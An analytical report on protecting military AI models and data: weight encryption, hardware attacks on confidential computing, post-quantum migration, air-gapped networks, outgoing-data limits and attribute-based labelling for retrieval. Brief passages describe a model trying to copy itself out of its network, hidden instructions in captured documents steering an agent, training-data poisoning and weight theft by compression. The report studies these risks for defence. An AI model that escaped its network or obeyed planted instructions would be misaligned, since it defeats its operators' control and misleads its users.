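Encrypting the stored model weights makes them unusable to someone who steals a disk or finds a forgotten backup, one of the everyday failures in RAND's list of attacks. Encryption would also help if an enemy captured one of the containers of servers that DoD wants near the troops, provided that the crew had time to cut the power and the hardware security module (HSM) erased its master key when someone opened it. If the enemy took the container while it was running, the weights would already be decrypted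 in memory. Encryption also does not protect the weights from an administrator who can log in to the model server while it runs or is allowed to request keys from the HSM.

The guidance suits DoD's situation closely. It is meant for owners of national security systems and defence contractors who deploy AI that someone else developed. The NSA announced it on 15 April 2024 with the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which together with the United States make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (NSA, 2024). The guidance also recommends keeping model weights in a separate, highly restricted zone with unneeded communication hardware switched off, and checking digital signatures on model files to detect later changes. Whether this advice has legal force is a separate question.

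In May 2025 the NSA and most of the same partners issued *AI Data Security*, which concentrates on the data that goes into a model, a subject the 2024 guidance treats briefly. It recommends recording where training data came from and signing each revision, so that nobody can add poisoned examples unnoticed. It also advises giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input. The application handling the analyst's request could then follow a simple rule for marking a summary, though it would mark some harmless answers too high.

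The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes US civilian security standards, published guidelines on protecting APIs in June 2025. They cover APIs both before and after they go live, starting with an inventory, because a gateway can't protect an API it hasn't been configured to cover. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting its general catalogue of security controls for AI agents, with one version for a single agent and another for several agents working together. Most of this is ordinary security practice applied to AI, and the model must still read the data it works on.

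### Protecting data while the model computes

When a user asks the model to summarise a report, the server's processors turn the report's words into numbers and multiply them by the model's weights. The processors need both the numbers and the weights unencrypted. Methods exist for computing on encrypted numbers, but they take so much extra computing that operators of large language models don't use them. An attacker who controls the server's operating system can therefore copy the question, the answer and the weights from memory.

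Confidential computing uses hardware to help protect a request while the model processes it. The processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts everything it writes from there to the memory chips, with a key that stays inside the processor. The operating system and any administrator logged in to it can read this data only in encrypted form. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia has offered a similar mode for its AI processors since the H100.

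The owner of the weights still has to know that a distant machine really is running in this mode, with the right software. Attestation provides the evidence:

1. As the software loads, the processor computes a hash of it.
2. The processor signs the hash with an attestation key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The server that holds the key to the weights checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved versions.
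4. If both are correct, it sends the key into the protected area, where the software decrypts the weights.

If an administrator adds a line of code that copies the weights to a file, the software's hash changes and the server doesn't receive the key. A developer could therefore put a model on a government's servers without giving the government's administrators a copy, and a ministry could rent commercial servers without showing the provider its reports. Both arrangements rely on the hardware keeping its keys secret.

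In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks that defeated this hardware with cheap equipment. Each attack used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket and gives access to the signals passing between them.

Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and British colleagues, used an interposer board that cost under $50 and worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. When the researchers flipped a switch, the board silently redirected memory addresses, so the processor fetched encrypted data from a location the attacker could control. This let them read and change data protected by Intel's SGX and bypass the attestation of AMD's SEV-SNP.

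WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, read memory traffic without altering it. It exploited the fact that the processors' memory encryption always produces the same result for the same value at the same address. WireTap used these repeats to recover an SGX machine's attestation key, with second-hand equipment that cost under $1,000. A follow-up, TEE.fail, did the same on DDR5, the memory in current servers, for a similar price. It extracted attestation keys from machines with Intel's newest protections, worked against AMD's SEV-SNP, and undermined the attestation of Nvidia's AI processors.

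The theft of attestation keys is the worst of these results. An attacker with a stolen key can sign a report falsely stating that a machine is running approved software in a protected area. The key server then sends the weights to a computer that the attacker can read freely.

All three attacks required opening the server, fitting the board and controlling the operating system. Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. That is a fair answer for remote hackers, but it is less reassuring to a developer worried about the operator, who owns the building and has as much time as it needs with the hardware. Confidential computing therefore gives decent protection against a dishonest administrator who can't enter the machine room, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to keep weights from a government that wants them.

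### What a quantum computer would break

Certificates, tokens, TLS connections and attestation all depend on a few mathematical problems being hard. A large enough quantum computer would solve some of them using Shor's algorithm, published in 1994. It could find the secret number *a* from gᵃ mod p, or its elliptic-curve equivalent, in a practical time. It could also factor the large numbers behind RSA, the other common system for keys and signatures. Nobody has publicly shown a quantum computer big enough to do this.

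Ciphers such as AES are much less vulnerable to quantum attacks. A quantum search would cut the work of guessing a 256-bit key from 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, which is still too many to be practical.

An adversary can record the analyst's encrypted request now, store it, and decrypt it in ten or fifteen years with a quantum computer that doesn't exist today. An informant's name would still be valuable then. According to *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026), the NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. Traffic between classified sites normally passes through additional NSA-approved encryption, so an adversary who tapped the cable would have to break that layer to reach the TLS connection.

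Forging today's login in 2040 would be pointless, so old recordings don't threaten signatures the way they threaten encryption. But once attackers can forge signatures, they can impersonate a server or sign a false software update. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that adding new certificates isn't enough to prevent this, because every machine that still trusts the old certificate authority remains exposed until someone removes that authority from its trusted list.

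### The NSA's replacement suite

Post-quantum algorithms run on ordinary computers but rely on problems that no known quantum method can solve quickly. The NSA's list of algorithms for national security systems is the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0). Stern (2026), who leads the agency's quantum-resistance work, presented the list in March. The table shows it alongside the algorithms it replaces.

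| Job | Common today | Effect of a quantum computer | CNSA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a key | Elliptic curves, RSA | Broken | ML-KEM-1024 |
| Signing certificates and messages | Elliptic curves, RSA | Forgery | ML-DSA-87 |
| Signing software and firmware | Elliptic curves, RSA | Forgery | LMS or XMSS, for this specific use |
| Encrypting the data itself | AES-128, AES-256 | Weakened | AES-256 |
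| Computing hashes | SHA-256 | Weakened | SHA-384 or SHA-512 |

ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based on mathematical structures called lattices. In simplified form, the attacker sees a table of numbers *A* and the result *b* = *As* + *e*, where *s* is the secret and *e* is a small random error. School algebra would recover *s* if there were no error, but no fast method is known when the error is present and there are enough unknowns. The drawback is that lattice schemes send more data. In TLS, each side sends 32 bytes for an X25519 exchange and 1,568 bytes for ML-KEM-1024. The difference won't matter in a data centre, but it might on a weak radio link.

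The first deadline is 1 January 2027. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* says that all new commercial national security systems must support CNSA 2.0 by 2027. A system can support the new algorithms without using them. Stern (2025) expected new purchases from 2027 to be "capable of" quantum resistance, all systems to reach that baseline by 2030, and quantum resistance to be in place in 2031. *The 2027 Procurement Gate* also cites an NSA document under which products already validated against certain NSA-backed requirements remain approved "for the life of that validation". An AI server bought in January 2027 may therefore still legally use the old algorithms.

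Other federal agencies follow a separate order that President Trump signed in June 2026. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the order sets a 2035 deadline for completing the move to quantum-resistant encryption, but high-value systems must move their key exchange by 2030 and their signatures by 2031. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the order moved the federal deadline up from 2035 to 2030. The two accounts agree if Otto means the key exchange deadline for high-value systems.

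### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up the change immediately. It did so because US AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, according to a joint statement it issued that day with CISA and the White House cyber office. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that eight technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, backed the faster timetable.

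Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming the source. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

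They did not name the algorithms. Soghoian (2026) complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's only statement did not name them either, and that the experts who know which algorithms are involved are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. Everyone else has had to look for clues in the NSA's advisory.

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. In the advisory, the NSA tells operators to look for every elliptic curve except the larger P-384 and P-521, but not for RSA. Valsorda also noted that the NSA long discouraged hybrid key exchange, which combines an old algorithm with a new one, but now accepts it. Latacora (2026), in *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026*, also identifies the curves as the likely weak point.

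Hurst is less sure. The NSA's earlier rules already required P-384 or large RSA keys, so the list would look much the same without any discovery. This is a good objection to the argument from the list, but it doesn't explain why the NSA changed its position on hybrids. Haste alone might explain that. The later statement by Anthropic and OpenAI fits Valsorda's reading, but it would fit other algorithms too. Either publication of the names or an independent rediscovery would settle the question.

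Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery is new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, did not expect criminals to be able to use it and told journalists that the threat would remain "the domain of national security" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The threat therefore matters less to bank customers than to armed forces, which have to defend against the states that could use it.

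If Valsorda is right, much depends on whether military systems already follow the NSA's rules. Matishak and Martin note that none of the methods the advisory tells operators to remove are approved for national security systems. But commercial software commonly prefers X25519 or P-256 unless someone changes the settings. A model server that a supplier built for ordinary customers and then installed on a classified network is a likely place to find either one. Intel's SGX also signs attestation reports with a P-256 key, so a practical attack on that curve could let someone forge the reports without opening a server.

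The advisory's six steps start with an inventory of where an organisation uses cryptography and include moving to TLS 1.3, which the new key exchange requires. Progress has been uneven. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. One security company's chief executive told gHale that 95% of its customers' certificates still use 2,048-bit RSA and none are post-quantum. Both figures can be true because a browser update changes the key exchange, while replacing certificates takes work from every organisation that issues or checks them.

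The new algorithms are also open to doubt. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattices and, according to Otto, said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA over the long run. Latacora explains that the speedup appears only on problems much larger than the ones these two algorithms use. The joint statement describes the undisclosed weaknesses as unrelated, and the NSA has not changed its recommendation. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES. Those attacks did not affect systems in use.

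Since CNSA 2.0 uses lattices for both key exchange and general signatures, a real break in lattice cryptography would affect both. Waiting to adopt it isn't safer, because a quantum computer will break elliptic curves and RSA in any case, and a hybrid keeps the key exchange secure unless both of its algorithms are broken. But operators should expect to change algorithms again. Software can be updated, but hardware is harder to change because the key that checks a device's firmware may be fixed at the factory. Hurst suggests asking suppliers to demonstrate how a device would change the algorithm that checks its firmware, and buying something else if the change requires a new circuit board. DoD is about to buy a great many AI servers and can still ask for this demonstration in the contracts.

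## The case for keeping the model inside a sealed national network

Encryption protects a connection, but the warnings of December 2026 showed that the mathematics behind it can be weaker than people thought. A network with no outside connection is less exposed to such weaknesses, which is one reason to run the most valuable models behind an air gap.

### The argument for isolation

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, give a detailed public design for an isolated AI network. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to withstand attacks by the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. Contributors include security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former NSA cybersecurity director, though they don't necessarily endorse the whole draft. Much of the detail comes from US rules for buildings where people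 handle the most sensitive intelligence.

An attacker on another continent can search thousands of connected servers for an unpatched flaw with little effort or risk of arrest. If the target has an air gap, the attacker has to recruit someone inside, tamper with equipment or files before they are brought inside, or enter the building. Each takes more effort and gives the defender a chance to catch somebody.

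Few people could help an attacker. Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five levels. Only those at the highest level may enter the protected area without an escort, and they must enter in pairs. Critical operations on the model need two people's approval. Entrances let one person through at a time, shielding blocks stray radio signals, and the rules ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones.

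Isolating a model protects users' prompts as well as the model itself. Ron Wilcom, of the contractor Clarity Business Solutions, argues in Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* for keeping models inside the protected network "so prompts and outputs never cross uncontrolled boundaries". A model on a local network also keeps working when an enemy cuts a cable or jams a satellite. The supplier cannot switch it off remotely either, as Anthropic has said of the fixed copy of its model on DoD's networks.

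A newer argument for a sealed network is that the model itself might try to escape. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out of the network as a kind of insider, and many of the defences against spies would hinder it too. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI is rebuilding its research network so that one compromised job can't reach the internet by itself. It began this work after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and after its own tests suggested that an upcoming model might have critical hacking abilities.

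### Inside an air-gapped cloud region

An air-gapped cloud region is a group of data centres that offers the usual cloud services, such as storage and rented servers, without a connection to the provider's public cloud. It needs its own login service, certificate authority and log store, because it can't use the public ones. Governments are the main customers, and NATO also wants a cloud for classified work.

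An air-gapped network can span several sites. In the SL5 design, encrypted links join the sites, and each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that even this would protect a long-distance link from the most capable states.

Within the network, the design puts the model weights in a smaller zone called a weight enclave, which must fit in a single building. Only systems that need direct access to the weights go inside, and the enclave's servers run only software that staff have tested and signed. Users, chat applications and document stores stay outside and reach the model through an API, so an intruder who takes over an analyst's terminal can send questions to the model but can't open its files.

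### Importing a fixed copy

Someone still has to bring the model in. DoD doesn't publish its procedure, but a careful import would go roughly like this:

1. The developer exports the weights and the software that runs them, computes a hash of each file, and signs the hashes.
2. A courier brings the files on an encrypted drive, or staff send them over a one-way link.
3. On a separate machine, staff check the signatures and scan for malware. Some model formats can run code when a program opens them, so staff convert those to formats that hold only numbers.
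4. Testers run the model away from live data and look for unsafe behaviour.
5. The operator signs the approved version, and the servers refuse to load anything else.

The copy then stays the same until staff import another. A commander can be confident that the model in use today is the one that passed last month's tests, whereas a public service may change its model at any time. However, each improvement or security fix from the developer has to go through the same steps.

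None of these steps reliably catches poisoning during training, and new data carries a similar risk. Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data held in an isolated area for automated checks and human review, but they concede that current checks can't reliably stop a sophisticated adversary.

### Moving data between networks

A military model needs new data far more often than new weights. Much of that data comes from less sensitive networks, so staff must copy it to the model's network. They can carry discs or use a cross-domain solution, a controlled device or service that moves data between networks of different classification. People often call a network with an electronic cross-domain solution air-gapped, although strictly speaking it isn't.

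The simplest kind is a data diode, which sends data one way over an optical fibre. The sending side has a light source, and the receiving side has only a light sensor, so nothing can travel back. Even an attacker who controls the software on both sides can't reverse the flow. Because the receiver can't report a missing piece, the sender usually adds redundant data.

A diode works well for moving data up, from an unclassified network to a secret one. Moving data down is harder, because secrets can leave with it. Operators therefore use a guard, which inspects each item, accepts only known formats, checks the classification marking, and may rebuild the file to remove hidden data. Free text often needs a human reviewer as well. Summaries by a language model are especially hard to check, since they have no fixed format and their markings may be wrong. An agent can also write them much faster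 than people can review them.

A captured document can carry hidden instructions through a diode into the sealed network. An agent there might obey them, but it would have no network route for sending files to the attacker. Instructions that make a summary wrong still work, because the attacker doesn't need to receive anything.

### Limits on outgoing data

A large model's weights take up far more space than its answers, so an operator can limit the data leaving the model servers to a rate that is enough for the answers but makes stealing the weights very slow. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes a preliminary version of this limit that the company introduced in 2025. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds "even if other mechanisms are bypassed or detection fails". *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes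 leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used.

For example, a model with 500 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up 1,000 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter. If only 1 gigabyte a day may leave the servers, a thief would need about 1,000 days to copy out all the weights, even if legitimate traffic used none of that allowance.

A competent thief would compress the weights before sending them out. Operators commonly halve or quarter a model's size to run it more cheaply, and a thief can go further because the stolen copy doesn't need to work straight away. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small Alibaba model, Qwen2-1.5B, to about a sixteenth of its size and then repaired it with extra training. Its accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. The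 repair took 1 billion tokens of text, against about 7 trillion for the original training.

Brown and colleagues think compression of up to 100 times is possible, but the evidence for this is thinner. It comes largely from their measurements of how closely the compressed weights of a bigger model, Llama 3 70B, matched the originals, and they didn't repair that model and test its abilities.

The defender is also less likely to notice a faster theft. If the chance of noticing it is a fixed *p* each day, the theft goes unnoticed for *T* days with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. The table uses an invented daily chance of 1%.

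| Illustrative theft | Data to move | Time at 1 gigabyte a day | Chance of going unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1,000 GB | 1,000 days | 0.004% |
| Compressed 4 times | 250 GB | 250 days | 8% |
| Compressed 16 times | 62.5 GB | 63 days | 53% |
| Compressed 100 times | 10 GB | 10 days | 90% |

A removable drive avoids the limit. At 1 gigabyte a second, a fast portable drive could copy all 1,000 gigabytes in about 17 minutes, and a 16-fold compressed copy would fit on a cheap memory card. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief has no physical access, so their figures don't cover this case. Preventing this kind of theft requires blocked ports, searches at the door and a rule that nobody works alone.

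The defender can respond to compression with a tighter limit. At 0.1 gigabytes a day, stealing the model compressed 16-fold would again take 625 days. But the limit must also leave room for users' answers. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten pages of 500 words a day, or 30 kilobytes at about six bytes a word. At that rate, 100,000 users, roughly as many as Maven has, would need 3 gigabytes a day. Unless their answers were compressed, even a 1-gigabyte limit would be too low.

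Text compresses well, usually better than model weights do, which helps the defender. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes using this by having the most capable model send only very short answers to a weaker model outside the enclave, which would write the full text. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's working notes before an answer leaves the enclave. These methods would help a staff that wants written summaries, but a unit that wants generated images or speech would need a much looser limit on outgoing data.

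The limit also has to apply to every outgoing connection at every place that stores the weights, as *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out. One forgotten backup on an ordinary server would defeat it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends allowing messages out only in reply to requests, with strong identity checks on whoever sends the requests. A thief then couldn't simply have a compromised server send out a stream of data.

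### Insiders and infected drives

Classified networks have lost data even though they are separated from the internet. In 2008, malware from an infected flash drive spread through US Central Command's networks, including classified ones. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from classified systems and carried them out on a disc.

Neither case involved model weights. Manning had ordinary access to the documents, but ordinary access to an AI system shouldn't include its weights. Isolation therefore protects the weights, which perhaps a few dozen people need to handle, better than it protects documents open to hundreds of thousands of cleared users. An air gap does little to stop an analyst from asking the model to summarise files for an improper purpose and memorising the answer.

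Commercial experience with limits on outgoing data is weak evidence of how well they would stop spies on the inside. Anthropic designed its 2025 measures to protect weights from attackers other than states. The post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes a version of the company's policy that puts "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope, but armed forces have to plan for them.

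Defenders of isolation reply that a two-person rule forces a foreign intelligence service to recruit two people, or to recruit one and fool the other. Thiergart and colleagues describe their vetting as the closest a private company can get to government clearances, and they don't know whether it is enough. Defenders can point out that a defence ministry already has clearances, investigators and criminal penalties. But Manning also had a clearance, so I would put more weight on the two-person rule than on vetting.

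### Slower updates and missing data

Isolated networks tend to run older models. Wilcom, who supports isolation, concedes that there is a "parity gap" because commercial clouds get new AI services and their security improvements much earlier. This delay matters more in AI than in most software. Vincent reported that Emil Michael, DoD's research chief, said the leading developer changes every month, "maybe every week".

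The clearest public figure for the delay comes from GenAI.mil, a network without an air gap. It received Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight weeks after commercial customers did, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). Karen Dahut, the head of Google's public-sector business, said Google gets approval faster than competitors because it separates government users by software rather than in physically separate data centres. Dahut was selling that design, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, new models would usually take longer than eight weeks to reach a physically separate network.

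Classified users have had to wait for more models. In May 2026 Andrew Mapes, then a senior official in the CDAO, said more would arrive within a few months as part of a plan to cover all classification levels (Federal News Network, *AI & Data Exchange 2026*, 2026). In September, Mazol was still describing this as a plan, although Maven already had some leading models. Contracts, security approval and a shortage of servers could all have contributed to the delay, so the air gap may explain only part of it.

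A sealed network can't borrow spare processors from a public cloud. Cameron Stanley, DoD's AI chief, said in September that the department lacked computing capacity and should choose models of the right size for each job, according to Harper. On that basis, defenders of isolation can reasonably argue that many staff tasks don't need the newest model, and that a smaller one that testers know well may be more useful than a better one still waiting for approval. This argument is weaker for cyber defence, where an enemy may already have the better model.

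Separate networks also make it harder to combine information. Wilcom warns that storing data separately for each classification level duplicates it and loses context. A model can't retrieve a report that nobody has copied to its network. Wilcom also notes that an analyst who asks about missiles will get poor answers if the document store mostly covers tanks.

### Twenty minutes at home, four hours at work

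An anonymous US official told Vincent in September 2026 that work that takes 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription would take four hours on government systems, 12 times as long. The official said that GenAI.mil had no API access, didn't let users build agents and couldn't work inside an email inbox.

Other accounts contradict parts of this. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* announced a tool that all personnel could use to build assistants without writing code. By mid-April, users had built more than 103,000 assistants and were running about 180,000 sessions a week, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026).

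Silas Schaeffer, a contractor for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also reported that an API had recently opened. But in *Improved but incomplete*, an opinion article in DefenseScoop, Schaeffer described frequent connection failures and called the agent builder largely a customisable chatbot. For example, an agent could write a daily news brief, but it couldn't email it or read files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system.

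The official probably meant agents that act across email and other software, which Schaeffer couldn't build either. The disagreement about the API is harder to explain. DoD may have given access only to some offices or later withdrawn it, or the official may not have known about it. In late September, Stanley said the department was reconsidering how it integrates agents. DoD does not appear to have announced general API access or agents that work inside an inbox by early December.

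The four-hour figure is weak evidence against air gaps, because GenAI.mil isn't air-gapped. The Department of War advertises that the portal checks answers against Google Search. An API can also run entirely inside a sealed network. The official was mostly describing the effects of missing features. A sealed network could have the same problem if its operators are slow to approve connections between programs. Staff may then be tempted to do the work at home.

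### Measuring losses and delays

Neither side can show how often isolated and connected AI systems lose model weights or data. A simple count of known breaches would mislead, because isolated networks attract more determined spies and their operators keep losses secret. A useful comparison would count losses per system per year, separate stolen weights from leaked documents, and match systems by the value of what they hold and the strength of their attackers. It would also record how long each loss went unnoticed.

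Real thefts of weights may be too rare to show how much isolation helps, so DoD would also need to stage some. It could give teams the same budget, time and inside help to attack an isolated installation and a connected one running the same model. The NIST security controls that Thiergart and colleagues build on already include tests of whether data can escape. Some teams should work only from outside and others with a recruited administrator, because isolation should help much more against attacks from outside.

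DoD should measure how much isolation slows work just as carefully. Glassman, a senior DoD research official, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) that there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for all the efficiency gains from AI. But DoD could time similar staff on the same tasks, with the same model and tools, on sealed and unsealed networks. If isolation stopped many more thefts and added only a few minutes per task, the case for it would be very strong. If teams with inside help managed the theft equally often on both networks, DoD would do better to spend any additional money on controlling what insiders can reach.

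## The case for labelling data and checking every user

An air gap does little to stop an intruder who is already inside, or someone like Chelsea Manning, who had authorised access. The opposing view starts from such cases. Its supporters assume that somebody will eventually get into any network large enough to be useful, and that contractors and allies need to be on it anyway. They would therefore label each report, often encrypt it too, and have software check every request afresh, whichever network it comes from.

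DoD took up this view in its first zero trust strategy, which conceded that China and other attackers "often breach the Department's defensive perimeter and roam freely within our information systems" (DoD, 2022). The officials were arguing for a large new programme, which gave them a reason to describe the old defences as failing, but later events support them. Stone and Satter (2026) report that in November 2026 hackers breached Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform, which could put tactical, personnel and logistics data at risk. Whether labels would have helped depends on how much the hackers could read once they were in.

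### What DoD means by zero trust

Zero trust is a security design that checks every request, even those from inside the network. DoD uses NIST's definition, under which neither a computer's location nor its owner is enough to make it trustworthy. GovCIO Media's *New Zero Trust Overlays Codify DOD Cybersecurity Strategy* quotes Les Call, who directed DoD's zero trust office, comparing the idea to a house with locks on the inside doors, where a burglar who gets through the front door is still stuck in one room.

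Under the strategy, staff assume that an attacker is already in the network. They divide it into small segments, give each person and program only the privileges a task needs, and monitor behaviour continuously. A user who logs in at nine can therefore lose access by ten if their laptop fails a security check in between. The strategy sorts the work into seven "pillars", with data as the central one.

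DoD aims to have 91 of its 152 zero trust activities, the "target level", in place by the end of fiscal 2027 (30 September 2027). The other 61 make up the "advanced level", due by fiscal 2032, according to SC Media's *Updated Pentagon zero trust strategy release imminent*. DoD official David McKeown said that not every system needs the advanced level but that national security systems might, the Department of War reported. A classified AI system could well fall into that group. The Department of War's *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (2025) gives the 2032 date for unclassified and secret IT systems generally.

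Early progress was slow. According to *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* (Lopez, 2025), DoD's 58 components had completed 14% of the target-level activities by February 2025. Colonel Gary Kipe of the zero trust office said DoD needed to make progress soon on data tagging and on a shared system for managing users' identities. Every access decision needs both. In May 2025 the department's inspector general told four organisations to update and resubmit their zero trust plans (DoD OIG, 2025).

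The identity system was still a problem in November 2026. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs DoD's shared networks, asked companies to propose a new one. Mitchell (2026), in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*, reports that the current system has "severe latency" when users cross from one service's systems to another's, and that its older authorisation software can't evaluate users' attributes dynamically. DISA was accepting proposals until 30 November and must deliver the new capability by September 2027, which looks optimistic. Meeting that deadline wouldn't complete the move to zero trust, which experts described as a moving target after the Cloud One breach, according to Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks*.

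The strategy covers the unclassified network and the secret one, so DoD is keeping its separate networks and adding checks inside them. The dispute is over how much those checks can achieve, particularly whether one network can safely serve people with different access rights.

### An access rule, written out

Older systems attach a list of permitted users to each file. With 100,000 users and a million documents there are 100 billion pairs to decide, and somebody has to revise the lists whenever an officer changes jobs. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) replaces the lists with a policy that compares attributes of the user, the data and the situation. A policy for an intelligence archive might allow user *u* to read document *d* only if all of these are true:

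1. clearance(*u*) ≥ classification(*d*)
2. country(*u*) ∈ releasable(*d*), the set of countries that may see the document
3. operation(*u*) ∈ operations(*d*), the set of operations the document concerns
4. *u*'s computer has passed a security check in the past 24 hours

One program checks each request against the policy, and another program in front of the archive allows or blocks it. When an officer leaves the port operation, a clerk changes one of the officer's attributes, and the officer then no longer meets the third condition for any document about the port.

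In an everyday example from Voelker, a Navy official quoted by FedTech (2025), only cafeteria workers may update a lunch menu that carries the cafeteria's tag. Voelker would like an AI agent to write such rules. That would save labour, but a mistake in a rule affects every document it governs, so someone should first test each new rule on cases with known answers.

### Labels that stay with the data

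The policy needs labels that software can read, and NATO's standard for them is STANAG 4774. Each label includes the security policy it follows, a classification and a list of categories. A user needs to match only one entry in a permissive category, such as a list of countries, but must have access to every entry in a restrictive one, such as a list of special programmes. Isode (2026), a British software company, explains that software checks a label against a user's clearance but generally can't compare one label with another.

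A second standard, STANAG 4778, covers how a label is attached to its data, which is called binding. NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) gives the purpose as consistency across organisations, because partners can't trust each other's labels without it. A weak binding puts the label in the file's properties, where anyone who can edit the file can change it. A strong one puts a digital signature over the file and the label together, so changing either makes the signature fail. INFODAS, which sells labelling software, says that even the smallest change to the data invalidates the label and blocks release from a classified network. The file must then be labelled again, even if someone has only corrected a typing error.

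Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) complicates labelling because the software that prepares a document store cuts each report into passages, while the signature applies only to the whole report. The software has to check that signature, copy the label to each passage and protect the copies. Federal News Network reported that Ron Wilcom, the contractor who argued for keeping models inside the protected network, wants every passage to carry its classification, its source and any special restrictions. American reports also mark individual paragraphs, so a NOFORN report can contain releasable ones. Copying the report's overall label to every passage is safe, but it hides those paragraphs from allies who are allowed to read them.

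### Encryption that enforces the policy

A label has no effect on software that ignores it. The Zero Trust Data Format deals with this by encrypting the data and releasing the key only to users who meet the policy. XQ, a company that sells data-protection software, discusses the format alongside ACP 240, an allied publication on data-centric security. It works roughly like this:

1. The author's software encrypts the report with a new key.
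2. It encrypts that key so that only a key server can recover it, and stores the result in the file with the label and the policy.
3. It uses the report's key to compute a check value over the policy, so nobody can loosen the policy unnoticed.
4. A reader's software sends the encrypted key, the policy and proof of the reader's identity to the key server.
5. The server compares the reader's attributes with the policy. If they satisfy it, the server releases the key to the reader's software and logs the decision.

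Someone who steals the file gets only encrypted data, even if an ally left it on an open server. The owner can later change the access rules on the key server, which stops new readers but doesn't affect people who have already copied the decrypted text.

A RAG assistant weakens the protection because it has to read reports to search them. The software that builds the index needs keys to every report it covers, so it becomes an attractive target. For each passage, the index holds a vector, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning, and attackers can sometimes turn vectors back into text. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an encryption method that cut the word overlap between such reconstructions and the original text from 83 to 12 on a 100-point scale. It also cites work showing that some databases keep "deleted" vectors in recoverable form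 until the index is rebuilt, so operators should rebuild it after deleting a report.

### Three reports and a British officer

Suppose a British officer with a SECRET clearance is on a coalition staff planning to land supplies at a port. The officer asks a RAG assistant which berth the ship should use on Friday. The document store holds three relevant reports, all about the officer's operation.

| Report | Marking | Content | May the officer read it? |
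|---|---|---|---|
| A | SECRET, REL TO USA, NATO | Berths 1, 2 and 3 are deep enough, and berth 3 is nearest the road | Yes |
| B | SECRET, REL TO USA, GBR | The crane at berth 2 is broken | Yes |
| C | SECRET, NOFORN | An informant says the enemy has mined berth 3 | No |

The clearance is high enough for all three reports, so access depends on the second condition of the policy. For report A, the software expands "NATO" into a list of members that includes the United Kingdom. That list has to be current, because the software would refuse a Swedish officer if it used a list from before Sweden joined in 2024. Report C lists only the United States.

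If the software filters before retrieval, it searches only the reports the officer may read. The model receives A and B and recommends berth 3, because berth 2 has no crane and berth 1 is further from the road. The system has enforced the policy correctly, but the berth it recommends is mined. No change to the filter would fix this. An American with the authority to do so has to write a releasable version of report C that mentions the mines and leaves out the informant.

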